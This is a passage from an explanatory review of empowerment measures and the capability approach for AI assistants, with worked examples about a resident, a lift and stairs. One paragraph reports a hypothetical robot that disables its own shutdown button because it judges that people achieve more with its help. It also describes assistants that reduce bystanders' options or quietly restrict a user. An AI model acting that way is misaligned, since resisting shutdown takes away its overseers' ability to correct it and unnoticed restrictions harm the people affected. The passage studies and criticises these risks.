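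Influence is also different from success. Suppose a lift has a button for each of the four rooms, and someone rewires it so that every button leads to the wrong room. The resident's choice of button still determines where she goes, so she has 2 bits of empowerment, as before. But until she learns the new wiring, she never reaches the room she wants, and only a measure based on reaching goals will detect the loss. In random simulated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal attainment and a third measure based on how much people's behaviour reveals about their goals. The measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

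People also give up options for good reasons. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. The researchers do not want an assistant to discourage people from having children. Silva-Leander made a similar argument about nuns who take a vow of poverty.

### Bystanders

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues mention a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. They tested for this effect in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes to increase the user's empowerment. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, this assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. More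 capable assistants did not always do more harm.

The simulations hold the other people's way of behaving fixed while they calculate each person's empowerment, so Basu's objection to individual capability sets applies here too. If ten managers had such assistants, each calculation might include the same free meeting room, even though the managers couldn't all use it at once.

Heitzig and Potham try to protect bystanders by combining everyone's power into a total that gives the most weight to those with the least. In one version, each person contributes −2^(−power) to the total. Two people with 1 bit each contribute −0.5 each, or −1 together. If one of them loses her last choice, her power falls to zero and she alone contributes −1. The other's contribution is always negative, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss. This is a strong ethical commitment, but it protects her only if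 the assistant has measured her power correctly. If it thinks the resident has 1 bit when she has 2, it will misjudge how much she can lose before she has no choice left.

### Acting, asking and testing

An economist's wrong estimate does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an assistant acts on its estimates continually and may make them come true. Suppose the resident can climb the stairs but dislikes the upper rooms. The assistant has counted only the rooms she visits, and it clears the hall by stacking boxes on the stairs. Her true empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. The estimate stays at 1 bit and her movements don't change, so the records don't show the loss.

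Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using logs to monitor people's power, by comparing how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance. This could detect the rewired lift. It would help less with the boxes, because a resident who never tries to go upstairs leaves no failed attempts in the logs.

An assistant can, however, run experiments that few survey teams could, such as putting out a removable ramp on randomly chosen days. The ramp would change what the resident can do but probably not what she wants, as an exclusion assumption requires. If she went upstairs on 8 of 20 days with the ramp and on none of 20 days without it, the stairs were almost certainly stopping her. If she never went up, she might dislike the rooms, a heavy door might be stopping her, or she might have lost interest in rooms she could not use for years. The experiment can therefore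 reveal a restriction more easily than it can rule one out.

The assistant could ask whether she can climb the stairs. Her answer might contain the same errors as answers to capability questionnaires, but it would be easy to get and check. Ellis and colleagues avoided questions because they interrupt people's work. That is reasonable for a suggestion that takes a second to reject, but much less so for a decision about someone's stairs.

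Heitzig and Potham's robot asks questions to check whether a person meant what she said. In their example, she gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and slightly prefers quicker results. Her chance of getting what she wanted, adjusted for the delay, is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if she has to confirm the command once and 0.958 if she has to confirm it twice, so one confirmation is best. But these questions are about what she wants, and the robot still relies on its model for what she can do.

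The model can also give the robot a reason to resist people. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people can achieve more with its help. A robot whose model overstated how much it helps would also disable the button, removing an option people may need.

### Uses of the capability approach in AI

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) starts from the capability approach itself and uses it to distinguish assistance from paternalism, coercion, domination and exploitation. In their view, assistance must both make up for something a person cannot do and enable her to pursue projects that contribute to her real freedom or well-being. If the resident could not climb the stairs and also disliked the upper rooms, the ramp would raise her empowerment from 1 bit to 2 but would probably not meet the second condition.

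Heitzig and Potham object that an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply such an account, and that the list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. They prefer a measure that relies mostly on which states people can reach. The lamp with 16 colours shows the risk of relying too heavily on reachable states.

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities and interprets her as saying that none can be dropped without violating human dignity. This view is hard to reconcile with a single score in bits, because enough new options of one kind can make up for losing all the options of another.

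In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) plan to simulate the effects of homelessness policies in Barcelona. In their model, capabilities are the actions open to a person and functionings are the actions she takes. Conversion factors determine how likely an action is to succeed, while needs and values determine how rewarding it is.

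The first example has two sick people who both want to be healthy. One is a registered citizen and can either see a doctor or go without treatment. The other is not registered, so the rules allow them only to go without treatment. The registered person sees a doctor and recovers, and the other gets sicker.

The simulation's programmers specify both restrictions and preferences, so they can tell them apart. Real records of health and treatment would look the same for the unregistered person and a registered one who avoids doctors. Aguilera and colleagues have no results yet, but they intend to use data that charities collect each year and interviews about what homeless people need, which could supply some of the missing information.
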